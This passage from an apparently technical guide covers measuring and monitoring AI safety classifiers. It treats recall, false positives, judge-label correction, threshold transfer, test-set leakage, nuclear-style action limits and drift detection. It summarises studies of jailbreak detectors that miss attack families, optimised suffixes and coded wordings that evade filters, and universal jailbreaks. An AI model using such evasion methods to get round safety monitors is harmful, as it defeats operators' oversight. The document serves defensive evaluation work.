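The exact odds differ a little because misses come in whole numbers. If the operator treats 12 or more misses in 150 as a sign of drift, the test detects a drop in recall to 90% about 83% of the time and raises a false alarm in 7% of re-tests when recall is still 95%. With a cut-off of 13 misses, these figures are 75% and 4%. Choosing between the two cut-offs is a question of action limits, which the next section covers.

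The figure of 150 also depends on knowing the old recall exactly. If the old recall was estimated in an earlier test on different items, each test needs about 340 items. Running the same items both times is more efficient, because the operator can look only at items whose outcome changed. Suppose 10 items go from caught to missed and 2 go from missed to caught. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 10 or more of the 12 would be new misses only about 2% of the time.

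When a model's replies vary between attempts, adding more prompts usually narrows the margin of error more than repeating each prompt. In Jordan's 60-question test of how an earlier refusal affects Opus 5, going from one attempt per question to ten narrowed the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. With ten attempts per question, going from 10 questions to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7.

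Breaking results down by group leaves few items in each. With 300 violations split evenly across ten languages, each language has 30, and catching 28 of them gives a 95% interval from 78% to 99%. Even with an interval that wide, the test would reveal a language in which the classifier catches almost nothing. If that language made up 5% of violations, overall recall would fall only from 95% to about 90%. An operator who examines 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the results are independent, so a surprising result for one group should be checked with new items from that group. If the mix of groups in the test set differs from the mix in real violations, overall recall should weight each group by its share of the real ones.

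Overall accuracy cannot replace the two error rates. The classifier in the example makes about 1,005 errors a day on a million exchanges, so it is right 99.90% of the time, but a program that blocked nothing would be right 99.99% of the time. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) argues that accuracy here should mean precision and recall.

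### Looking for misses in live traffic

A test set may not resemble what users are doing this month, so it helps to measure accuracy on live traffic too. The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure this way. If people review a random sample of 400 of the example's 1,095 daily blocks, they will find that about 91% were harmless, give or take 3 percentage points. This gives a false-positive rate of 0.100%, give or take about 0.003 percentage points.

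Recall is far harder to measure, because the misses are hidden among the exchanges that passed. There are 5 a day in about 998,900, or roughly 1 in 200,000. A team that reviewed 10,000 passed exchanges every day would find one miss every 20 days on average. If recall fell to 85%, misses would triple and the team would expect to find three in that time, but chance could easily produce either number whether or not recall had fallen.

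Sampling exchanges with high scores more often makes the search cheaper. Wei and colleagues found in a simulation study that sampling separately from bands of classifier scores gives an unbiased estimate of recall with fewer labels. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) develops a related method, called importance sampling, for rare categories and very small labelling budgets. The analyst gives each exchange a known probability pᵢ of selection and counts each miss in the sample as 1/pᵢ misses. If C is the number of violations the classifier caught, estimated from a review of its blocks, then

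estimated recall = C / (C + Σ 1/pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the misses in the sample.

Suppose that 4 of the example's 5 daily misses are among the 10,000 passed exchanges with the highest scores. Reviewing 1,000 of these each day finds a miss about every two and a half days. This is eight times as often as the random audit, for a tenth of the work. Each miss found this way counts as 10, because the review covers only one in ten of these exchanges.

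The remaining daily miss is among about 989,000 exchanges with lower scores. If the team ignores these exchanges, it estimates recall at 96%. If it samples 1,000 of them a day, it will probably find nothing for years, but a single find would count as 989 misses. In a month with 2,850 caught violations and about 120 estimated misses from the upper band, one find would cut estimated recall from 96% to 72%. Sampling is right on average, but the estimate for any one month can be badly off.

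A bigger concern is that the classifier under test produces the score. In the earlier example of a new coded wording, the classifier missed 11 disguised violations a day and 4 ordinary ones. If the disguised ones all had low scores and the ordinary ones high scores, an audit of the upper band alone would estimate recall at 96% when it was actually 85%. Using scores from a different classifier reduces this risk, unless the coded wording evades both. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) combines weighted sampling with labelling by a language model, which cuts the cost of each review but adds the model's errors.

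The operator can instead seed the traffic with probes, which are test inputs with a known right outcome, and count how many the classifier catches. The operator decides how many violations to send, so it doesn't have to search for rare ones. However, the choice of probes can bias the result. Probes copied from old blocks or public sets overstate recall because the classifier has already been exposed to similar inputs, while probes that specialists designed to defeat it understate recall. Short probes from new accounts may also miss what happens in long conversations. Seeded probes are good for checking that the same violations get the same treatment as last month, but measuring what share of real violations the classifier catches requires violations by real users. The logs must mark every probe so that probes don't distort the traffic figures or get test accounts banned.

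### Correcting for wrong labels

A few wrong labels can badly distort a measurement of a small rate. If 3 of 1,500 supposedly harmless items violate the policy and the classifier rightly blocks them, the measured false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.3% and appears to break the limit. Recall is less sensitive to wrong labels. If 9 of 300 supposedly violating items are harmless and the classifier rightly passes them, measured recall falls from 95% to 92%. Testers should therefore recheck every apparent false positive by hand, which takes little time because there are few of them. They should also recheck a random sample of items on which the label and the classifier agree, since correcting only the apparent errors makes the classifier look better than it is.

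With written refusals, the usual problem is a judge that mislabels some of the replies. The operator can correct the overall rate without finding each mistake. Let θ be the true refusal rate, q₁ the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and q₀ the share of real answers that it recognises as answers. The rate that the judge reports is then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Its two parts are the refusals that the judge recognises and the answers that it mistakes for refusals. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from epidemiology:

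θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose that q₁ is 0.95, q₀ is 0.97 and the judge reports a refusal rate of 12%. The corrected rate is 0.09/0.92, or 9.8%.

The operator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from replies that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes it. If n is the number of replies that the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of real answers and real refusals that people labelled, the variance is approximately

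[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

With 1,000 judged replies and human labels for 100 answers and 100 refusals, the corrected rate of 9.8% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Most of that comes from the uncertainty in q₀, because most replies are answers. Labelling 180 answers and 20 refusals instead reduces the margin to about 3.4 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to choose the split.

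The correction fails when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator, Youden's J, is then close to zero. It also fails in practice for very rare events. In the example's traffic, a judge that recognises 99% of harmless exchanges would wrongly label about 10,000 a day as violating, so a small error in the estimate of q₀ would shift the corrected daily count by more than the 100 real violations.

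Reusing a judge's error rates after a model update is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two judges on two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, applying a single set of error rates to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

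Fiedler's judges graded correctness, not refusals, and some were very weak, but the same thing could happen on a smaller scale with a good judge of refusals. Suppose a model refuses 10% of prompts before and after an update, but its new refusals are politer and the judge recognises only 80% of them, down from 95% before the update. Correcting with the old error rates would make the refusal rate appear to fall to 8.4%. The operator needs new human labels after each model update to rule this out.

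### Thresholds that don't carry over to real traffic

Even when the labels are correct, the false-positive rate is misleading if the harmless prompts aren't like the ones users send. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond AUROC* with detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals and one that measures how unusual the text looks. They ran each with four openly available chat models, on twelve families of published attacks.

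Each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The detectors were then tested on two collections of real users' prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat. One detector, MTK, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. The curated prompts tended to get lower scores than real ones, so the thresholds were too low for real prompts.

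With 200 prompts, chance could explain a false-positive rate of up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, and the false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the problem was the kind of prompt rather than the sample size. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

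Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false positives back under control, but much of the apparent protection had depended on the excess false positives. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. An operator who had measured false positives on curated prompts and recall on attacks would have believed that the detector caught nearly every attack with a 5% false positive rate.

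ROC-AUC, the ranking measure from the previous section (AUROC in this study), would not have revealed the problem. It averages over every possible false-positive rate, including many that no operator would accept. Suppose every attack in one family scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. ROC-AUC for that family is 0.92, which looks good, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts lies above all these attacks, so the detector catches none of them.

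The results came close to this extreme. With Llama-3, MTK had a ROC-AUC of 0.918 on one attack family but caught only 0.2% of those attacks. With Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of the same family at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, no detector based on internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families, although average ROC-AUC reached 0.962. The limit in the running example is five times stricter than that target. A re-test should report recall for each kind of attack at the threshold in use, together with the false-positive rate on recent real traffic.

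Some detectors also depend on a bank of reference examples, so a change to the bank calls for a re-test of every family. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts with examples that resembled the family it was missing, then reset the threshold. With Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change slightly lowered detection of that family and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Re-testing only the targeted family would have shown 100% detection with Llama-3 and a slight drop with Mistral, but missed the losses in the other eleven.

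The chat models were small, some were several years old, and the attackers did not adapt to the detectors, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current commercial system. They are detection rates for attack prompts and do not measure how much harm was prevented. The team hand-checked 40 replies that an automated benchmark had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them.

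### How test sets age

Every test set leaves out violations that nobody thought to include. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for such gaps mathematically. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, drew boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 known harmful texts, and calculated the lowest score anywhere inside each box. All three classifiers had lowest scores below the threshold, despite good results on ordinary tests. But the low-scoring points couldn't be turned back into text, so possibly no real request would ever land there. The result rules out a guarantee that the classifiers would flag everything inside the boxes, but it doesn't show how often they would fail in use.

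A once-adequate test set can also lose its value through saturation, when nearly every system gets nearly every item right. XSTest, an older set that includes harmless prompts that look unsafe, is close to this point. The six models Jordan ran on it refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its harmless prompts, compared with 15.2% to 45.2% on the newer FalseReject. Most XSTest items now lie far from any model's implicit threshold, so a moderate shift leaves their outcomes unchanged, and an operator who relied on them could miss a rise in wrongful refusals.

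Leakage is harder to notice. A model's developer may accidentally train on published test items, and an operator's engineers may add the items that a classifier missed to its next training set. Either way, the score on those items improves, even if the classifier is no better at catching new violations. A team can also overfit to a test set without training on it, by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. If ten classifiers all have a true recall of 95% and their errors are independent, the best of them will typically score nearly 98% on 150 items.

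Published results may contain the same bias. MTK's developers released it with one random seed per model, and the seed determines the choice of reference examples and other details. Tehabsim and colleagues compared each released seed with about 50 others. The released seed had the highest average ROC-AUC for three models and the second highest for the fourth. The researchers draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds, but an operator who installs MTK with other reference examples should expect somewhat worse results.

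Replacing the whole set at every re-test would prevent most of this, but then the operator couldn't tell a worse classifier from a harder set. One compromise is to split the set. Of the 300 violating items in the example, 150 could form a stable core that stays secret and that nobody uses for training or tuning. At each re-test, the operator could replace a third of the other 150 with violations from recent audits, user reports and specialists. The harmless set needs the same split, with replacements sampled from recent traffic.

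Comparing results on the two halves helps to locate a problem. If recall falls from 95% to 85% on both, the classifier or the software around it has probably changed. With 150 items in each half, a gap of 10 points between them is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If recall stays at 95% on the core but falls to 85% on the new items, users have probably found new methods, or the core has leaked into training. To tell which, specialists can write new items that closely match the core in topic and difficulty. If the classifier does much worse on these than on the core, the core has probably leaked and needs replacing. The operator should then run the old and new cores side by side once, so that later results can be compared with earlier ones.

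## Setting accuracy limits and the interval between tests

A re-test produces two error rates, each with a margin of error. Before running the test, the operator should decide how accurate the system has to be, which results call for action, and when to test again. The limits in the running example, recall of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.2%, are assumptions. The right limits depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

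### Weighing a miss against a wrongful block

For everyday content, the operator can compare costs directly. If a miss costs m and a wrongful block costs b, a day's errors cost

m × (number of misses) + b × (number of wrongful blocks).

The table in the first section compares three thresholds. Lowering the threshold from the highest to the current one prevents 7 misses a day and adds 500 wrongful blocks, or about 71 for each miss prevented. Lowering it again to the lowest prevents only 2 more misses a day and adds 1,000 wrongful blocks for each. The current threshold therefore results in the least total harm of the three if a miss is between 71 and 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block.

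Suppose the operator sets the ratio at 200, so that one miss counts as much as 200 wrongful blocks. The current daily errors (5 misses and 1,000 wrongful blocks) then do as much harm as 2,000 wrongful blocks, and errors at the two limits (10 misses and 2,000 wrongful blocks) would do as much harm as 4,000. The operator has therefore agreed to tolerate twice the usual harm before it must step in.

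This calculation breaks down for rare catastrophic harms, because one miss could outweigh a year of wrongful blocks and nobody can put a credible figure on it. People who want such help may also keep trying. If a filter catches each attempt with a probability of 95% and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. With a probability of 99.9%, the chance is 2%. (Real attempts aren't independent, and the operator may ban the account before the twentieth.)

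Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from the harm instead. They estimate the expected harm per year from one kind of misuse as

aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards reduce the harm by wasting the attacker's time. If someone who needs r answers must spend E(r) hours getting round the safeguards, they reach the same chance of success E(r) hours later, and some will give up first. The developer pays specialists to attack the system, measures how long they need, and checks whether the added risk stays below a set level. The requirement is then a minimum effort to evade the safeguards rather than a minimum recall.

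Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that very cautious estimates risk "crying wolf". A recall limit would be hard to use here in any case, because a classifier would have to catch every item in a 400-item test to show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 99%. A classifier with a true recall of 99.5% would do that only 13% of the time.

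Catastrophic and everyday content therefore need separate limits. If one of the 100 daily violations in the example concerns biological weapons, missing every such request would lower overall recall by only about one percentage point. A narrow filter for that subject can also have a higher false-positive rate than a general one, as long as it acts on a small part of the traffic.

Accuracy can also differ a good deal between everyday categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, for each category that its moderation model detects. The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Part of the gap may come from how common each category was in the test data, since precision depends on the base rate, but if a customer applied one limit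 to all the categories, it would probably be too lax for some and unattainable for others.

The limits should be in writing before the results come in, because it is easy to decide after a score of 89% that 88% would have been enough. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, and only then collect evidence.

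### How nuclear engineers set a safety margin

The pass mark for a test needs to be stricter than the required accuracy, because tests have errors and accuracy can decline before the next one. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with instruments that shut down a reactor when, for example, the pressure gets too high. The reading at which such an instrument acts, called its setpoint, can drift. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation*, drift beyond permitted limits accounted for about 258 incident reports a year from 1976 to 1978, or 10% of all those that plants filed.

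NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft guide issued for public comment, describes the method for dealing with it in the most detail. The pressures in the following example are invented.

1. **Find the limit that must not be crossed.** The plant's safety analysis assumes that the shutdown begins by the time the pressure reaches 100 units. This is the analytical limit.
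2. **Add up the errors.** Two independent random errors of 3 and 4 units combine to √(3² + 4²) = 5. The instrument also drifts upwards by 1 unit every six months, so it drifts 3 units in the 18 months between calibrations. Drift in a known direction can't cancel out, so it adds in full. The total allowance is 8.
3. **Set the instrument inside the limit.** Technicians may leave it at 92 units or lower. This is the limiting setpoint.
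4. **Decide how much change is normal.** At the next calibration, technicians measure the setpoint before they touch it (the as-found value) and again after any adjustment (the as-left value). The as-found tolerance is the largest change since the last as-left value that they would expect from a healthy instrument.

Plants made mistakes in step 2. NRC's *Evaluation of Instrument Setpoints During Modifications* (1989) describes an inspection at the Zion plant in Illinois, where some calculations allowed for 12 months of drift although the interval between tests was 18 months. With the invented figures, this error would put the setpoint at 93 instead of 92, and by the eighteenth month the instrument might not act until 101. The calculation would still look complete, and the error would cause no problems in the first year.

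At Indian Point 2, in New York State, inspectors found several instruments that had drifted in only one direction from test to test. The plant hadn't tracked this and had combined drift with the other errors as if it were random. In the example, treating drift as random gives an allowance of √(3² + 4² + 3²) = 5.8 instead of 8.

Engineers have also disagreed about how drift builds up over several periods. If an instrument drifts by up to 1% in six months, the 2014 draft requires an allowance of 2% for a year, while treating the two periods as independent gives only 1.4%. The version the NRC adopted, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), mentions the disagreement and endorses an industry standard instead of repeating the draft's rule. It keeps one useful principle from that standard, which is to err on the large side when estimating the margin but on the small side when setting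 the as-found tolerance, because too large a tolerance would hide a faulty instrument.

### The same steps for a filter

In the running example, recall must not fall below 90%. Suppose the operator tests with 400 violating items. A classifier with a true recall of exactly 90% would miss 40 on average, but because of sampling error it would miss 29 or fewer in about 4% of tests and 30 or fewer in just over 5%. A test with 30 or more misses, a score of 92.5% or below, therefore does not show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, so the action limit is 92.5%. A classifier whose recall is still 95% would score that low by chance in only about 2% of tests.

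The false-positive rate also needs an action limit. The previous section's test with 15,000 harmless items allows 20 wrongful blocks, so the operator has to act at 21, or 0.14%.

The allowance for drift determines the interval. If the classifier's as-left recall was 95% and it loses half a percentage point a month, the 2.5-point margin above the action limit is gone in five months. That ignores the error in the as-left figure. If the 95% also came from a 400-item test, true recall could have been as low as about 92.8% on the first day. It would then fall to 90% in five and a half months, so a five-month interval would leave almost no time for a late test or a repair. With a three-month interval, if the test were three weeks late and the repair took another month, true recall would still be about 90.4%, even from the lower starting point.

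The operator also needs a minimum as-left value higher than the action limit. If a re-test gives 93% and the operator files it as a pass, drift of half a point a month would bring the expected score down to the action limit in one month. For a three-month interval, the operator should leave the classifier at 94% or better. The NRC inspectors found a similar gap at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, where technicians could leave instruments at the edge of the calibration range, and the instruments could then drift past the limit unnoticed.

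| Nuclear instrument | Filter in the example | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analytical limit | Required accuracy | 90% |
| Worst acceptable as-found value | Action limit | 92.5% |
| Limiting setpoint (worst acceptable as-left value) | Minimum as-left recall for a three-month interval | 94% |
| As-found tolerance | Change expected in three months from a left value of 95% | to between about 90% and 97% |

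The range in the last row allows for 1.5 points of drift and for chance error in both tests. Its lower end is below the action limit, so a falling score reaches the action limit first. The upper end still matters because a jump from 95% to 99% may mean that test items leaked into the training data, or that an update raised all the scores and increased the number of wrongful blocks. Under the 2014 draft, plants likewise investigate large changes in the safe direction. The draft accepts that about 5% of results from healthy instruments will fall outside the tolerance, provided they aren't too far outside or too frequent and someone records why they are acceptable.

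The NRC draft strongly discourages operators from shrinking a margin they find too burdensome, and suggests better instruments, more accurate test equipment or shorter intervals instead. For a filter, more accurate test equipment means a bigger test set. With 1,600 violating items, the action limit would move to about 91.25%, and drift of half a percentage point a month would take seven and a half months to use up the margin.

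The comparison with nuclear instruments fails in one important respect. The NRC judged that setpoint drift had very little effect on safety, partly because pressure or temperature changes fast in a serious accident. An instrument that has drifted slightly therefore acts only a little late. A harmful request's score doesn't keep rising, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets through a request that scores 0.49. The NRC also cited the use of different kinds of instrument to detect the same accident, and noted that identical ones would tend to drift together. Two classifiers that take their inputs from the same language model could likewise fail together.

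### Lengthening or shortening the interval

The drift of half a point a month was an assumption, and no manufacturer supplies a drift rate for a filter. The operator has to work out the rate from past as-found and as-left results, which requires testing the classifier before adjusting it. If engineers retrain it before testing it, they get a good as-left figure but never learn how far it had drifted.

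Nuclear plants had to make this kind of case when better fuel let them run for 24 months between refuelling shutdowns, during which they did much of their calibration. NRC's *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991), known as Generic Letter 91-04, lists what a plant has to confirm before it lengthens the interval from 18 months. The main points carry over to a filter:

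- Past as-found and as-left records show that drift has only rarely exceeded acceptable limits. If it has done so more often, the interval should not increase.
- The records are good enough to estimate the drift rate with high confidence.
- The plant has projected the drift over 30 months, because the rules let it postpone a test by 25% of the interval.
- It has compared that projection with the drift assumed in the setpoint calculation and changed the setpoint or the safety analysis if necessary.
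- It will keep monitoring the results after the change, to check that the projection was right.

Following the third point would have prevented the error at Zion. An operator who plans a test every three months but sometimes runs it three weeks late should calculate the margin for an interval of almost four months.

Estimating the rate is harder than it sounds. Castrup (2005), in *Calibration Intervals from Variables Data*, does it by taking each as-found value minus the previous as-left value and fitting a line or curve to these changes against the time elapsed. He advises against setting the interval at the point where the fitted line crosses the limit, since by then about half of such instruments would already be outside it. The interval should end when confidence that the instrument is within its limits drops to a chosen level. With a straight line and the example's limit of 90%, the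 interval T is the solution of

90 = 95 − dT − k√(u² + s²(1 + T²/Σtᵢ²)),

where d is the average monthly drift, u is the uncertainty in the as-left figure, s is the scatter of past changes around the line, tᵢ are the lengths of past intervals, and k depends on the confidence level and the number of records.

Suppose the operator has records from eight three-month intervals, in which recall fell by an average of half a point a month with a scatter of 1.5 points. The fitted line reaches 90% after ten months. With 95% confidence (k = 1.94) and an as-left uncertainty of 1.1 points, the formula gives a test interval of about two and a half months. The three-month interval that was acceptable with a known drift rate is therefore slightly too long when the rate is estimated from two years of noisy records.

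This result is somewhat cautious, because chance error in 400-item tests would produce a scatter of about 1.6 points even if the drift were steady. If all the scatter comes from the tests, quadrupling the number of items would halve both uncertainties and extend the interval to nearly six months. Running the same items each time would also help. For a filter that drifts slowly, the size of the test set may affect the interval more than the drift does.

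Simpler rules lengthen the interval after a pass and shorten it after a failure. Castrup reports that calibration laboratories tried such rules in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the rules failed to control the share of instruments still within their limits at the next test. The running example suggests why. A classifier whose recall has fallen to 92.5% still passes nearly half its tests, so it has more than a one in five chance of passing twice in a row. If the operator then doubled the interval, it would be testing the classifier less often when it was due for repair.

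Generic Letter 91-04 contains a more careful rule of this type for inspecting steam generator tubes. Plants may extend the interval to 40 months after two consecutive inspections fall in the best category. If an inspection at that interval falls in the worst category, they must return to intervals of at most 20 months until the results improve. Inspecting more tubes can also justify a modest extension. Because the rule uses graded results instead of pass or fail, the operator of an AI system can imitate it only if the test records contain scores.

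The operator should also keep separate records for each category and language. Castrup notes that when a laboratory records only whether an instrument passed as a whole, one unstable part shortens the interval for the whole instrument. If only the newest language in the example drifts quickly, the operator can test that language every month and the rest every quarter.

### Events that call for a test at once

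Records from one system don't show how its replacement will drift. At the Dresden 3 nuclear reactor in Illinois, engineers replaced mechanical instruments with electronic ones that drifted more, then adjusted the new instruments to the old setpoints. NRC inspectors found that nobody had analysed whether the existing test interval was still short enough. A new classifier that inherits its predecessor's threshold and test schedule has the same problem. It needs a test immediately, then further tests at short intervals until it has its own records.

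AISI's list of occasions for testing AI systems after release includes significant model updates, new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for a specialised field, and longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. It also includes outside discoveries, such as a new way to circumvent safeguards. For a filter, the list might look like this:

| Event | What to test |
| --- | --- |
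| New version of the guarded model, or of a model that feeds a classifier | Both sets of items in full, before release if possible, and the model's own refusals |
| New classifier or threshold | The same items with the old and the new version |
| Change to the written policy | Both sets after relabelling, with extra items from the categories that changed |
| New template, system prompt, length limit or routing | The same items before and after, including long texts and every route into the system |
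| New abuse pattern, reported by users, reviewers or researchers | Fresh items of that kind |
| New product, language or group of users | A fresh sample of harmless traffic, and violations typical of the new use |

Most of these tests can use fewer items than a scheduled test if they use the same items before and after the change. Testing for a new abuse pattern takes few items at first, since a classifier that catches only 9 of 20 examples clearly has a problem.

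The operator doesn't always learn of an event in time. OpenAI tells customers that it plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously, and that policies based on the model's scores "may need recalibration over time". The accuracy figures OpenAI published in June 2026 date from the model's release in September 2024, and the company notes that they don't cover more recent datasets or models. A customer that sets its own thresholds on those scores needs to run its own tests, and can't rely on announcements to decide when to run them.

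### Whether a calendar helps when software changes in steps

The drift allowance assumes that accuracy declines gradually, but one can object that software doesn't behave this way. Unlike a pressure sensor, a classifier doesn't wear out, and its weights stay the same until someone replaces them. The 2014 NRC draft itself describes a setpoint stored in a digital system as "not subject to drift". If accuracy changes only when someone changes the system, quarterly tests between changes will find nothing, and the operator should test after every change instead.

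The objection holds for steps. A margin of a few points gives no protection against them, because an update can lower recall by much more than that, as one did when it halved recall in Shire and Kim's tests. Testing on a fixed schedule gives only weak protection. If recall in the example suddenly drops to 85% on a random day, the next quarterly test will come about 45 days later on average. By then the classifier will have missed about 450 more violations than usual. A test on the day of the update would have prevented nearly all of those misses.

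But the NRC draft's remark applies only to the stored number, and the sensor that supplies the reading can still drift. A filter's threshold is likewise fixed, but its traffic changes without any release. People find new wordings one at a time, and the point at which enough of them have done so to matter does not appear in any log. How fast this happens is uncertain. Xin and colleagues found recall only half a point below its target on later news-site comments, but those commenters had less reason to evade the classifier than someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot.

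Triggers also depend on someone noticing the event, recognising that it affects safety and ordering the test. The engineers at Dresden knew they were replacing the instruments but didn't reconsider the test interval. Suppliers may update a model without notice, and a change to a template may look too small to justify a re-test. Five such changes that each reduced the result by half a point would use up the example's whole margin. A scheduled test finds the combined loss without anyone having to suspect it, and it limits how long an unannounced change can go undetected.

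So the operator needs both kinds of test, and the drift rate isn't the only thing that limits the interval. The other is how long the system can safely stay broken. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation in which a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks answers to any forbidden question, suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because a novice needs a long time to turn answers into large-scale harm. They allow the developer one month to correct the problem, which would leave at most two months to discover it. If that is less than the interval calculated from drift, the shorter one should apply. (A law may also set a maximum, and a mechanism that can fail completely without anyone noticing needs its own calculation.)

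If an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days of finding a jailbreak, even the one-month correction would be too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open problem. Even for slower harms, they prefer continuous testing to periodic testing because it is hard to predict how risk will change between tests. They suggest, for instance, paying outsiders for every jailbreak they report.

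## Watching for drift between tests

A quarterly re-test leaves about 90 days in which a filter could fail, so operators also watch live traffic, nearly all of it unlabeled. The number of blocks is easiest to watch, but, as the first section showed, it barely changes when recall falls. In the running example, even a fall in recall from 95% to 80% would lower it only from about 1,095 a day to 1,080. Daily counts vary by chance, so it would take about a month to tell the two averages apart. A 1.5% rise in harmless traffic would offset the drop. A rise in violations from 100 to 119 a day would too, because the weakened classifier would again catch 95.

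A better monitor has to use something other than the decisions, such as the scores, the texts or the classifier's internal state.

### Comparing new scores with old ones

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a standard way to monitor scores. It has four steps:

1. **Freeze a reference.** While the system is working well, the operator stores a sample of its scores and doesn't change it afterwards. If the reference kept updating, it would follow a slow drift and hide it.
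2. **Slide a window.** The monitor keeps the most recent w scores, for example the last 100. Each new score pushes out the oldest.
3. **Measure the distance.** After each new score, the monitor computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the window and the reference.
4. **Compare it with an alarm level.** The operator sets this level beforehand by running the monitor on traffic in which nothing has changed.

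The KS distance is

D = maxₓ |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|,

where F_w(x) is the share of scores in the window that are at or below x, and F_ref(x) is the same share in the reference. If 96% of the reference scores but only 81% of the window's are at or below 0.1, the gap at that point is 0.15. D is the largest such gap at any score.

The alarm level has to allow for repeated checks, which raise the chance of a false alarm just as testing many groups at once does. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a common test, repeated on a rolling window after every new observation, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Leong avoided this by running the monitor on 50 quiet streams, recording the highest D in each, and setting the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those maxima. With only 50 streams, that level depends on roughly the two highest maxima, so it is rather uncertain.

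How much this kind of monitor can reveal depends on how many scores move. In the earlier example, where an update raised every harmless score by 0.21 standard deviations and doubled the false-positive rate, D would be about 0.08. Chance rarely takes D above 0.03 in a single check of 2,000 scores, so the operator would probably learn of the problem after about three minutes of traffic.

The fall in recall to 80% is much harder to detect from scores. If only the 15 newly missed exchanges change their scores, 0.0015% of the day's traffic has moved, and D can't change by more than that. In a window of n scores, chance alone produces distances of up to about 1.36/√n, so detecting the change would take a window of about eight billion exchanges, or 22 years of traffic. Watching only the scores just below the threshold shortens the window, but if that band holds 10,000 exchanges a day and all 15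 land in it, the window would still have to cover nearly three months. A score monitor can detect a loss of recall quickly only if the same cause also moves the scores of ordinary traffic, as an update to the underlying model often does.

### What Leong's experiment measured

Leong ran the KS monitor on the scores of two small safety classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two large ones, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of one of five new kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish (the English-based creole of Singapore), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with a suffix that a program had optimised to fool DeBERTa. Leong tested each classifier on each new kind with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800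 runs.

A run counted as a success if the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a paired stream without a change. By this measure, which Leong calls control-validated detection, the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It raised an alarm on every changed stream, and the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, successful alarms came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change.

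The table gives the average delay in prompts over both window sizes, and the share of quiet streams with a false alarm.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Suffixes | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
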